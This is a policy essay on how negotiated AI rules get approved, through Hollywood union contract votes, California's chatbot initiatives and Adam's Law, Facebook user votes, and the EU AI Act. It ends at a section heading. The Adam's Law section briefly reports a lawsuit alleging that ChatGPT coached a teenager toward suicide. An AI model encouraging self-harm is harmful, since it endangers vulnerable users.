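Many of these rules concern digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer's appearance or voice. A "synthetic" is an AI-generated character who looks human but is not a copy of anyone recognisable. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets several new rules beside the old ones:

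| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Using a replica the producer did not make | Performer's consent, at any price the two agree | Consent, at least the daily minimum rate, and payments for reuse |
| Using a replica to dub a film into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Altering a performance with a replica | No new consent if the change fits what was "scripted" | Only a script the performer had by the last day of acting the scene counts |
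| Using a synthetic in a human role | Notify the union and bargain | The same, and the synthetic must bring "significant additional value" |

Another new clause bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. If studios could finish their films with replicas, a strike would cost them less, which would raise their disagreement payoff in the next round of bargaining. The clause helps protect the actors' bargaining power, provided it still applies after the contract expires. This condition matters because the 2023 strike began just after the previous contract had run out.

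The union did not get everything people expected it to ask for. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes a proposal called the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the union what a human actor would have earned in the role. Studio sources said the idea was a non-starter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

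The "significant additional value" test replaced it, and the contract does not define the phrase. A producer has to show that the synthetic adds value over both a digital replica and a live actor. If the union disagrees, it can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what an actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects a dispute to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will itself discourage producers.

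He may be right, but it means the members approved a procedure for settling disputes without knowing how often it would let studios replace actors. The Good Friday Agreement left the terms of disarmament similarly vague, but the actors at least have an arbitrator who can decide what their terms mean.

### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, also went on strike in 2023. According to DLA Piper (2023), the contract it won says that AI cannot write or rewrite scripts and that companies must tell writers if material they hand over was AI-generated. The two sides could not agree on whether studios may use scripts to train AI. They reserved their rights and agreed to meet at least twice a year if the guild asked.

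The 2026 contract kept these rules and made a little progress on training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The company does not have to agree to pay. The actors' contract contains a very similar clause.

AI was a small part of what the writers voted on. The WGA said its main concern was its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in extra contributions over four years. In return, members' maximum out-of-pocket cost for in-network care rises from $1,000 to $2,500 a year, and they will have to earn more to qualify for cover. A writer who wanted compulsory payment for AI training could not vote No without also voting against the rescue of the health fund. When the guild announced the result, it listed gains in health contributions, pay and residuals,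 but none on AI.

The actors' package was just as mixed, including annual pay rises of 3 per cent and a plan to merge two pension funds, which members had been waiting for since their unions merged in 2012. As with the earlier bundles, the total vote does not show what members thought of any one clause.

### What the members' votes show

Members of both unions approved their 2026 contracts by large majorities, but far fewer people voted than in 2023.

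| Vote | Yes | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, October 2023 | 98.9% | 8,525 votes |
| Actors, December 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% |
| Writers, April 2026 | 90.38% | 4,738 votes |
| Actors, June 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% |

The actors' results come from SAG-AFTRA for 2023 and from TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* for 2026. In 2023, about 30 per cent of eligible members voted Yes and 8 per cent voted No. In 2026, about 18 per cent voted Yes and fewer than 2 per cent voted No. Support rose among those who voted, even though a smaller share of eligible members voted Yes.

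The 2023 strike probably explains much of that year's high turnout. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Members Ratify Contract With Overwhelming 99% Majority, Ending Strike* reports that only 4,155 writers voted on their 2020 contract, so the 2026 figure was closer to normal. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* puts the guild's membership at more than 11,000, which means at most 43 per cent voted in 2026.

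Low participation can be a sign of satisfaction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that people widely expected ratification and that a walkout never seemed likely. Before the talks, the union's president, Sean Astin, had tried to attend every meeting at which members discussed their demands. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), these meetings produced "a very long list of proposals". If negotiators have already learned what members will accept, as Putnam's theory predicts, the final vote should be uneventful. But members who felt that their votes would make no difference would also not have voted, and the participation figures don't distinguish them from satisfied members.

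The actors' approval rate is a poor measure of support for AI rules in particular. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors' strike* (2023) gives approval rates of 92 per cent in 2014, 76 per cent in 2017 and 74 per cent in 2020. The 2014 contract, approved long before the union had any AI protections, was slightly more popular than the 2026 one. In 2025, SAG-AFTRA members voted 96.9 per cent in favour of contracts for commercials that contained both AI rules and $218.4 million in new earnings and benefits.

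Members' right to vote on a contract still matters even if they seldom reject one. Boeing's machinists rejected a contract their leaders had recommended, and Hollywood's studios have to allow for the same outcome.

Only the union's members vote, however. The studios approve the deal through the alliance that negotiates for them. Non-union actors, audiences and the AI companies that might buy training licences have no vote, although the rules affect them too. Limiting the vote this way is reasonable for a labour contract, but it would be a poor way to authorise rules for the general public.

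Both contracts expire after four years instead of the usual three, because the studios wanted more stability. SAG-AFTRA agreed to the extra year only after the employers made it worthwhile, so the union in effect accepted a longer wait to renegotiate the AI rules in return for gains elsewhere. AI can change a lot in four years, but another negotiation and vote will follow in 2030.

### California's rival initiatives

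Californians can put a proposed law directly to the voters if they collect enough signatures. Two organisations set out to do this after Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on children's chatbots and vetoed a stricter one in October 2025. The bill he signed, by Senator Steve Padilla, required safeguards against suicide and regular reminders that the user was talking to an AI. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had backed the bill he vetoed. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that lobbyists for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had opposed it.

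Common Sense Media filed an initiative on 22 October that would have kept minors away from certain chatbots and made companies pay damages for harm. OpenAI filed its own on 5 December, largely repeating the law Newsom had just signed. Senator Steve Padilla's office called OpenAI's initiative deceptive and accused the company of trying to freeze future safety rules. According to CalMatters, under both initiatives, the one with more Yes votes would prevail.

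On 9 January 2026, the two organisations announced that they had merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The new text would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, as well as a right for people to sue. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that the state's attorney general would instead enforce the merged measure through financial penalties.

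The merger took the stricter option off the ballot. Voters would no longer be able to choose between a stricter and a weaker set of rules, only accept or reject what the two sponsors had agreed. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, made the fair point that the merger would avoid confusing voters with competing measures.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a vote

The prospect of a vote could still influence the merged text, because each sponsor had to consider what would happen if the two initiatives competed. Suppose, for example, that strictness runs from 0 to 100, with OpenAI's initiative at 30 and Common Sense Media's at 80. Each has an even chance of becoming law, so the average outcome of a contest is 55. Each extra point of strictness gives Common Sense Media one unit of utility and takes one from OpenAI, and a campaign would cost them both the same amount.

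Under Nash's rule, the sponsors agree on 55 and avoid the campaign. If both believe that the stricter initiative has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the average outcome is 65, and they agree on that. Voters can therefore move the bargain towards what they want without voting, as long as the sponsors have judged their opinions correctly.

Money moves it too. Suppose the chances are even again, but a campaign would hurt Common Sense Media as much as losing 20 points and OpenAI only as much as losing 4. The product of their gains is then

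(x − 35)(59 − x)

which is highest at 47. The advocacy group accepts weaker rules because it has more to lose from a fight. California had a recent example of how expensive such fights could become. In 2020, companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $200 million on a successful initiative that exempted them from giving drivers full employment benefits. Steyer himself said that a quick bill in the legislature "would save us a lot of money".

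Nobody has published the two sponsors' private estimates of their chances, so the example cannot explain the actual terms. It does show why a threatened vote is a weaker guide to public opinion than a real one. The bargain depends on what the sponsors think voters want and what each can afford to spend, and if they are wrong about voters, there is no vote result to correct the mistake.

### A company at the drafting table

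Other child-safety campaigners disliked the deal. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports on a letter from two Californian groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California. The groups thought the measure defined "severe harms" so narrowly that companies might escape responsibility for emotional distress. John Bennett of the first group said he was initially alarmed that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out advocates who had been working together on legislation.

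EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that wrote to OpenAI in March (EPIC, 2026). By then at least seven families had sued the company over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. Common Sense Media maintained that it had written the measure itself and that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

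A regulated company's agreement does not by itself discredit a settlement, since employers also help write labour contracts. The more serious problem was that Common Sense Media had no mandate from California's parents comparable to that of a union's negotiators, who answer to the members who will vote on the contract. Other groups that claimed to speak for parents objected. A statewide vote would have let parents and other voters reject the text, but only after two organisations had chosen it.

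The critics also worried that the rules would be hard to change later. According to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, the legislature normally needs voters' approval to amend an initiative they have passed. This one would have allowed amendments consistent with its purpose with a two-thirds vote of the legislature and the governor's approval. Bennett feared that lawmakers could not respond quickly enough to new dangers. The same threshold would have made it harder for companies to get the rules weakened, but that would help little if the rules were too weak to begin with.

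Published accounts disagree about what kind of measure it was. CalMatters describes an amendment to the state constitution, which would need 874,641 signatures, and quotes Padilla's objection that this would make later revision unnecessarily difficult. Ballotpedia describes an ordinary law, which would need 546,651. The difference matches California's rules, which require signatures equal to 8 per cent of the votes in the last election for governor for an amendment and 5 per cent for an ordinary law.

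### From the ballot to Adam's Law

From the start, the sponsors had left open the option of going through the legislature. Common Sense Media (2026) said in January that it would use "every path available", through lawmakers or voters. In mid-March, EPIC's coalition was still asking OpenAI to "fully withdraw" the initiative. The initiative needed verified signatures by 25 June to appear on the November ballot, so the plan for a vote that year was over by then at the latest.

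The rules that became law were in SB 1119, a bill by Padilla and two state assembly members, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him.

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes tense talks between the bill's authors and OpenAI. OpenAI said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill's requirements because it does not allow users under 18. The people involved did not disclose which points were most contentious.

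The main provisions changed considerably over the eleven months:

| Text | Main rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's initiative, October 2025 | No access to certain chatbots for minors; no smartphones during the school day | Damages, with a right to sue |
| OpenAI's initiative, December 2025 | Telling minors that the chatbot is an AI; suicide-prevention procedures | Reports to a state office |
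| Merged initiative, January 2026 | Age checks, parental controls, no simulated romance with children | Audits, the attorney general and financial penalties |
| Adam's Law, September 2026 | Age checks, parental controls, time limits, alerts to parents about self-harm | Liability for failing to take reasonable precautions |

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law had broad support, including from OpenAI. It went further than OpenAI's first initiative and added time limits absent from the sponsors' January summary. It also made companies liable for failing to prevent harms such as encouraging self-harm or emotional dependence.

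The threatened vote may have helped bring this about. OpenAI had publicly accepted age checks, parental controls and audits when it endorsed the merged initiative in January, so it could hardly tell lawmakers in the summer that such rules were unworkable. Lawmakers who disliked the initiative's two-thirds rule also had a reason to pass a bill before voters could approve the initiative.

But the legislature did not need an initiative to make it act, since it had already passed the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. OpenAI's position changed more, and the company had other reasons to compromise, including the lawsuits and a wider decision to help shape state laws instead of trying to stop them. Some advocates also thought it feared an Australian-style ban on social media for children. Once the June deadline had passed, nobody could threaten to put the question to voters that November.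 The initiative probably mattered most in the early months, when it made OpenAI commit to some of the terms.

Voters never ratified either bargain. Their elected representatives approved Adam's Law, but unlike voters in a referendum on a finished text, they could amend the bill, and the law's authors had taken part in the negotiations. Padilla had argued for the legislative route partly because hearings let the public comment before the text is final. That route also let five companies press for changes in private, and at least one obtained an exemption.

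### Facebook's user votes

In an earlier experiment, Facebook both wrote the rules and decided when a vote on them would count. After users protested against new terms of service in 2009, the company promised to let them vote on future changes, but the result would be binding only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part.

In April 2009, about 665,000 Facebook users voted on the company's proposed new terms, and roughly three quarters of them preferred the new terms. Facebook had about 200 million users, so turnout was around 0.3 per cent. A binding result would have needed 60 million votes, but the company adopted the new terms anyway.

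In December 2012, Facebook asked users to vote on changes that included abolishing the voting system. About 669,000 people voted, and 88 per cent of them opposed the changes. Facebook had around a billion users by then, so about 300 million had to vote for the result to be binding. The company treated the vote as advisory and made the changes.

Facebook's new terms took effect both times, although users approved them in the first vote and rejected them in the second. Macedonia's turnout quorum gave opponents a reason to stay at home, but Facebook's threshold gave supporters one, because low turnout left the decision with the company, which wanted the change. To block it, opponents had to get hundreds of millions of people to vote.

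The Facebook votes were not about AI, and the company had not bargained over the terms with any organisation that represented users. But an AI company with hundreds of millions of users might well consider a similar scheme. Few people will study a legal document about a free service, and a turnout of 30 per cent is hard to reach even when voters are motivated. Turnout in SAG-AFTRA's 2026 vote was below that, although members' own pay and pensions were at stake.

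### Legislatures as ratifiers in the European Union

The European Union approved a much larger set of negotiated AI rules through its legislative process. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, first settled their own positions. Their negotiators then agreed on a common text in December 2023. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

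This resembles Putnam's two-level game, because each institution's negotiators needed the approval of the body that sent them. Parliament could still have amended the agreed text, but any change would have needed the Council's consent and might have undone the deal, so in practice members faced something close to a yes-or-no vote. Unlike the Greek or Colombian electorates, they had already influenced the bargain by setting their negotiators' position.

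Both institutions also approved a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. It banned apps that create fake nude images of people and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The fallback gave the amendment's supporters an advantage. Under the original Act, many of the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment came into force. Rejecting the amendment would have put companies and regulators under the old timetable almost at once, whether or not they were ready. Members who welcomed the ban but disliked the delay had to weigh the two together, much as the writers had to weigh AI training against their health fund.

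### The White House accord

In the United States, by contrast, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord consists of voluntary commitments, and neither Congress nor the public voted to ratify it.

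Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

Doing without a vote saved time. The accord's first deadline falls about three months after the signing, whereas the EU needed five months just to approve a text its negotiators had already agreed. But the accord's authority comes only from its signatories' consent, and its force depends on their continuing to honour it. The EU's Act also covers companies that opposed it, because the bodies that ratified it could make law for everyone in their territory.

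## Whether ratification gives bargained rules authority

A legislature's approval gives negotiated rules legal force, as it did for the EU's AI Act. A referendum can do the same, though some are only advisory. Supporters of ratification usually also think a Yes vote gives people who took no part in the bargain a reason to accept the result.

Authority can refer to what people believe. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. Authority can also mean that people ought to comply, whatever they believe. The two can differ, since a clever campaign might win acceptance for an unjust settlement, and voters might reject a fair one because they distrust its negotiators.

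### Whom a Yes vote binds

Suppose a developer, a regulator and a hospital agree on safety rules for the AI controller of an electricity grid, and 60 per cent of voters approve them. The negotiators already have a reason to follow the rules, because they agreed to them. For them, the vote mainly confirms that the deal will go ahead. Approval would have added more in Cyprus, where the two leaders had agreed to a procedure but never to the plan itself.

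People who voted Yes have consented to the package, though not to each clause. Someone who approves a weak rule because the alternative is no rule has not agreed that the rule is strong enough, and she can start campaigning for a stricter one immediately.

People who voted No have refused the text, and taking part in the vote does not turn their refusal into consent. They may have voted only to protect themselves from a result that would bind them anyway. They can still have a reason to accept defeat if they had an equal vote, a fair chance to persuade others and no complaint about the procedure. Tierney (2009), in *Constitutional Referendums*, quotes Bellamy's view that a political process should produce outcomes that "all can agree to" as legitimate, even when some people disagree with them. English people in Germann's experiment on Scottish independence responded to outcomes they disagreed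 with in a similar way.

Children, people in neighbouring countries and people not yet born have no vote, and a majority cannot consent for them. When white South Africans voted Yes in the 1992 referendum, their vote gave de Klerk no authority over the black majority. People without a vote may have other reasons to follow the rules, such as that the rules are fair or prevent accidents, but those reasons would exist without a referendum.

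### The case for a public vote

A contract binds only its parties, but safety rules affect many people who could never all join the talks. The argument for ratification is that if everyone affected has an equal vote on the result, the rules have an authority over them that a private agreement lacks.

A vote also lets the public refuse a settlement. Tierney mentions the worry that institutions have a conflict of interest when they decide on their own powers. *The Citizen as Founder*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount, reports a preliminary review of the evidence, which suggested that, contrary to a common suspicion, legislators who write a constitution do not favour their own institution. The worry is more serious when a company helps write the rules for its own products, as OpenAI did in California.

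Finally, a vote makes endorsement public. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that democratic processes can show both that principles for AI are justified and that people have actively endorsed them. This endorsement makes the principles binding in a way they otherwise would not be. Even if a group of philosophers worked out perfectly fair principles, everyone else would be living under rules that others had chosen for them. Gabriel thinks this matters more for AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale than for weak ones.

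Voters might not need to decide everything. Gabriel describes a proposal by Prasad (2018) that divides an AI system's rules into tiers. People could delegate the rules for low-level goals, but the system's "constitution", which sets its fundamental goals and internal governance, would need stronger endorsement.

Tierney makes a similar distinction for states. In an ordinary referendum, voters replace the legislature in making one law, and the constitution still limits what they can do. In a constitutional referendum, they help decide who holds ultimate power. Tierney thinks the case for involving the people directly is strongest in constitutional referendums. One reason is Thomas Jefferson's argument that a generation has no more right to make laws for the next than one nation has to make them for another. Another is that powerful groups can use an old constitution to protect their position.

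On either account, the exact limit on short blackouts would not need a referendum, but a rule about who may change the limits might, as might one about whether anyone may deploy a system that could kill thousands of people. Tierney quotes the economist Bruno Frey, who argues that big questions suit voters better than small ones because they can be reduced to essentials and depend more on values than on expertise. Frey's argument is weaker for a negotiated text, where the details often determine what a principle means, as with the vague test for synthetic performers in the actors' contract.

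There is only weak evidence that ratification makes constitutions more legitimate, helps them last longer, and reduces conflict. Elkins and colleagues found "some limited support" for these effects. They also point out that drafters who expect a vote write a different text, so a ratified constitution may last because of its terms rather than because the public approved it.

### Whether voters can authorise what they do not understand

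The political theorist Jeffrey Lenowitz rejects the idea that a referendum allows the people to make a constitution their own. *Condorcet Jury Theorem and Popular Consent* (2021), a critical review of his article on the subject, reports his argument that voters would have to make a "meaningful choice" to do this. They must understand what they are creating, evaluate it and apply their own values and interests to it. Lenowitz thinks most voters lack the information to do so, through no fault of their own. Colombia's experience supports his view, since few people there knew even the maximum sentence under the peace agreement.

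In *Constitutional Ratification without Reason*, Lenowitz also examines whether ratification improves representation or makes a constitution legitimate. He concludes that no argument justifies recommending ratification regardless of circumstances. His conclusion still allows a vote where there is a particular reason to hold one.

The review replies that an electorate can choose well even if its members know very little. It relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. The review compares 55 experts, each right 95 per cent of the time, with 1,000,001 voters, each right 50.5 per cent of the time. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 4 × 10⁻²² for the experts and about fifty times smaller, 8 × 10⁻²⁴, for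 the voters.

Real voters don't judge independently, because they hear the same speeches and see the same advertisements. Suppose that in one campaign out of ten, a misleading claim lowers every voter's chance of being right from 50.5 to 49.5 per cent. Averaged over all campaigns, each voter is still right 50.4 per cent of the time. But the majority is almost certain to be wrong whenever the claim spreads, so the electorate decides wrongly in about 10 per cent of campaigns. The 55 experts could share a mistake too, so this example doesn't show that they would do better than the electorate.

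Condorcet's theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, but two districts may understand the rules perfectly and still disagree about which of them should bear the risk of a blackout. Even a correct decision may be uninformed, as when someone signs a contract without reading it and happens to benefit.

Lenowitz's standard may be too high for a veto, however. A patient can consent to surgery she could not perform, as long as she knows the main risks and alternatives and can ask someone she trusts. Voters with that much information can reasonably permit a settlement to take effect, even if calling them its authors would be an exaggeration. This claim is more modest than popular authorship, and it fits what ratifiers do, since they cannot change the text.

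*The Tenuous Connection between Popular Sovereignty and National Referendums*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, finds the essence of popular sovereignty in the conditions and principles that a constitution guarantees, not in any vote to adopt it. On this view, a constitution that abolished free elections would presumably lack popular authority even if 90 per cent approved it.

### How a yes-or-no vote affects debate

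Simone Chambers, a theorist of deliberative democracy, worries that a referendum can harm the discussion that comes before it. Deliberative democrats want people to exchange reasons and be willing to change their minds, but a majority that can win without the minority has little reason to listen to it. In *Deliberative Constitutional Referendums in Deeply Divided Societies*, Ian O'Flynn and Ron Levy quote Chambers's argument that referendums put so much weight on numbers that the losers will tend to see the result as "might makes right".

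Her main example is Canada's Charlottetown Accord. In 1992, participants in a series of conferences discussed constitutional reform constructively, and many of their proposals went into the accord. The public approved of the conferences, so supporters hoped the national debate would be as constructive. Instead, as the referendum approached, politicians began telling people that any concession to others would be a loss for their own side, and opinions hardened.

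A yes-or-no question can also hide what people think. O'Flynn and Levy discuss Roger Mac Ginty's argument about Northern Ireland using a 2017 survey, in which 45 per cent of people said they were neither unionist nor nationalist. Asked about the long-term future, 47 per cent wanted to stay in the United Kingdom with a devolved government, 14 per cent wanted direct rule from London, 20 per cent wanted a united Ireland and 3 per cent wanted independence. When the only options were staying in the United Kingdom or uniting with the Republic, 55 per cent chose to stay and 22 per cent to unite. Mac Ginty fears that a referendum of this kind would push people back into two camps. The survey shows only that such a question loses information. A vote on a compromise is also less stark than a vote on which state to belong to.

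Chambers prefers to consult the public and leave the final decision to representatives, as South Africa did with its interim constitution. O'Flynn and Levy reply that leaving the decision to representatives does not reliably reduce tensions either. The agreement that ended the Bosnian war never went to a popular vote, and they see little progress in Bosnia towards an effective democracy. Colombia switched from a popular vote to approval by Congress, but this did not end the dispute over its agreement.

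### Making a referendum more deliberative

O'Flynn and Levy think better design can meet much of Chambers's objection. With Hoi Kong, they developed the idea in *Deliberative Peace Referendums* (2021), where they argue that referendums should help the parties reach a settlement and then help it last. Their basic claim is that people will deliberate only if the institutions around the vote encourage them to.

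One such institution is the citizens' panel, a randomly chosen group that studies a question before everyone else votes. In Oregon, a panel called the Citizens' Initiative Review discusses a ballot measure, and voters receive its recommendations at home with their ballot materials. According to research that O'Flynn and Levy cite, voters trust the process quite a lot, and those who read the recommendations learn more about the measure.

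Panels can also change how divided groups see each other. After Catholics and Protestants deliberated together in Northern Ireland, each group thought the other more trustworthy, but only the Catholics thought the other group more open to reason. Tierney reports that many participants in deliberative events before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic changed their minds about how to vote.

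This is better evidence about people who take part in panels than about the millions who do not. Tierney cautions against extrapolating from a small event to a national vote, and the good discussion among participants at the Canadian conferences clearly did not spread beyond them. The Oregon research addresses this problem most directly because it studies ordinary voters. But voters can learn more about a measure without becoming willing to accept defeat on it.

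O'Flynn and Levy also want to let voters rank several options. They point to the Australian referendum, which failed although polls had consistently shown more support for a republic than for the monarchy. The ballot offered only a republic with a president chosen by parliament, and many republicans wanted to elect the president directly. Suppose 45 per cent of voters prefer the monarchy, 30 per cent a directly elected president and 25 per cent a president chosen by parliament. If those who want direct election prefer the monarchy to a president chosen by parliament, a yes-or-no vote on the parliamentary option fails 75 to 25. In a ranked vote, the parliamentary option drops out first because it has the least support. If its supporters' next choice is direct election, direct election wins 55 to 45.

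Ranking options is harder to combine with a negotiated settlement. Voters might prefer a text that one of the parties never signed and does not intend to carry out. To prevent this, all the negotiators would have to accept several complete packages before the vote. They might manage this for two or three versions of an AI specification, but it seems unlikely in peace talks that barely produce one text.

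### Unequal bargaining power

Another objection is that strong parties can get the terms they want from weaker ones and then cite the public's approval as proof that the terms are fair. Tierney describes a similar complaint as the standard objection to referendums, namely that political elites choose the question, offer only two answers, and bring the people in at the end of a process designed to produce a particular result. He replies that only some referendums are like this. In Northern Ireland, for example, parties from both communities had agreed on the text and the procedure.

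Tierney's reply shows that a fair process is possible, but we cannot tell from a vote count whether the process was fair. Suppose the grid controller would be worth 5 to the majority and would leave people living along the power lines worse off by 2. The majority can compensate them, unit for unit, with cheaper electricity. Representatives of the two groups bargain using Nash's rule. If the talks fail or voters reject the deal, there is some chance that the controller will go ahead without compensation; otherwise it will not be built.

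| Chance that the controller goes ahead without a deal | Compensation agreed | Result for the majority | Result for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 50% | 1.75 | +3.25 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.7 | +4.3 | −1.3 |

The more likely the controller is to go ahead anyway, the less the majority has to offer the minority. When the chance is 50 per cent, the minority accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than having no controller, because it expects to lose 1 without the deal and only 0.25 with it. In every row, both groups do better than they would expect to do after a No vote, so the deal could pass unanimously, even though the minority gains in one case and loses in the others compared with having no controller.

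A citizens' panel might expose the problem, but it could not honestly advise the minority to vote No. The remedy has to come before the bargaining, for example a law that bars anyone from switching on the controller without an agreement. As in the earlier votes, much depends on who controls the fallback.

### Minority concessions and majority approval

A vote can also undo a fair bargain. Suppose the law seems to bar the government from building a controller without a deal, so the negotiators agree on compensation of 3.5 and each group gains 1.5. During the campaign, a minister hints that the government could build the controller anyway. If voters in the majority think there is more than a 30 per cent chance of this, they expect to gain more than 1.5 by rejecting the deal, so they should vote No. They would then be rejecting the concession that persuaded the minority to sign. Many Colombians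 likewise objected to the terms that had persuaded the FARC to disarm.

The majority would have preferred the controller with no compensation, worth 5 to it, but it approves a deal worth 1.5 because the minority can block any deal that is better for the majority. A democrat might reasonably ask why a small group should have that power over a large one.

Whether ratification gives a bargained rule authority depends on what the veto protects. People along the power lines have a good claim not to bear the burdens of a project that benefits everybody else, and their veto forces the majority to take that claim seriously. A developer might have just as much power to block a deal because it can threaten to move abroad, but the threat doesn't entitle it to weaker safety rules. Nash's rule treats the two vetoes alike because it takes the disagreement point as given, and so does a majority vote, because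 it gives no special weight to either. Whether the bargain should survive the vote therefore depends on a separate judgement about rights.

Once people have decided that a minority's concession deserves protection, several rules can protect it. Concurrent majorities do so directly but make deadlock more likely. A supermajority gives weaker protection, but Qvortrup and Trueblood argue in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* that binding constitutional referendums need one even to deliver the simplicity and equality that make majority rule attractive. Compensation helps less when the dispute is about identity. Tierney notes that a constitutional referendum may impose on a minority an idea of who "the people" are that does not fit how its members see themselves.

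Some of the proposals for better deliberation could make a minority's position worse. O'Flynn and Levy suggest introducing a settlement's main provisions one at a time, perhaps over five years, or adopting the whole agreement provisionally and reviewing it later. They want to avoid what the Quebec politician Jacques Parizeau called "the lobster trap", in which people vote and then cannot get out. But each side usually makes a concession in exchange for another. If rebels give up their weapons in the first year and their seats in Congress come up for approval in the fourth, the majority can refuse the seats after the rebels have disarmed. A later review carries the same danger unless any change again requires the minority's consent.

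### Public authorship of AI rules

Abiri applies the question of authority to AI. Even if a well-aligned system safely pursues the right goals, people may still ask who had the right to choose them. Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms made it much easier for people to speak and organise, yet they faced a crisis of legitimacy because a few companies decided what everyone could see. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its content decisions. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's use of power less arbitrary but cannot explain why the company should have that power.

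The article recommends that countries make AI rules in institutions their people already regard as authoritative, explain the rules in familiar terms, and let anyone affected challenge a decision and get an impartial review. An official referendum could meet the first condition, which Facebook's votes on its own terms of service could not, but it would do little to meet the others. A person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system would still need reasons and an appeal, even if 60 per cent of voters had approved the system's rules.

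Abiri has also proposed "public constitutional AI", under which citizens would help draft a constitution that developers must use to train every frontier model in a jurisdiction. This would let people help write the rules, whereas ratification only lets them accept or reject them, but it is much harder to do on a large scale. Elkins and colleagues mention a report that Brazilians submitted 61,000 proposals to their Congress, and somebody has to decide which to use. Participation does not guarantee approval either. Chile tried to involve its citizens in constitutional change, and voters rejected two complete drafts.

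Software could summarise that many proposals, but Revel and Pénigaud (2025) warn in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* against treating its summary as the people's decision. They argue that there is no single collective will for an algorithm to discover, only more or less reasonable representations of it. Such summaries can help people understand one another and find common ground, but Revel and Pénigaud think it would be dangerous to make them binding or to use them to justify decisions politicians have already taken.

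A rule may be bad even if the public wrote and approved it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, support transparent public processes but insist that a norm's democratic origin is separate from its quality, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They want every AI system to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for law. Above that minimum, systems could adapt to different societies' preferences.

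This would limit what a vote could decide, and somebody would have to set the limit. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the standard and let outsiders challenge it. They admit that it comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part can be tested without relying on public opinion, as accuracy can be checked against reality. Their distinction is useful for safety rules, which usually involve both questions that can be tested this way and questions that can't. Engineers can test whether a forecast of blackouts is accurate, and a referendum would not change the result. But no test can settle how many blackouts a country should accept in return for cheaper power, or which district should have them, and the public's approval counts for much more on those questions.

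## Putting a formally aggregated AI specification to a vote

No government, company or group of users appears to have voted on an AI safety specification that a formal procedure aggregated from stakeholders' preferences. The nearest attempts cover only part of the process. In 2023, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company removed duplicates, changed the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. The participants influenced the text but did not ratify the finished version, and the principles were not mathematical statements that engineers could verify.

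The combined procedure below is therefore a design, assembled from parts that people have tried separately.

### From preferences to a certified system

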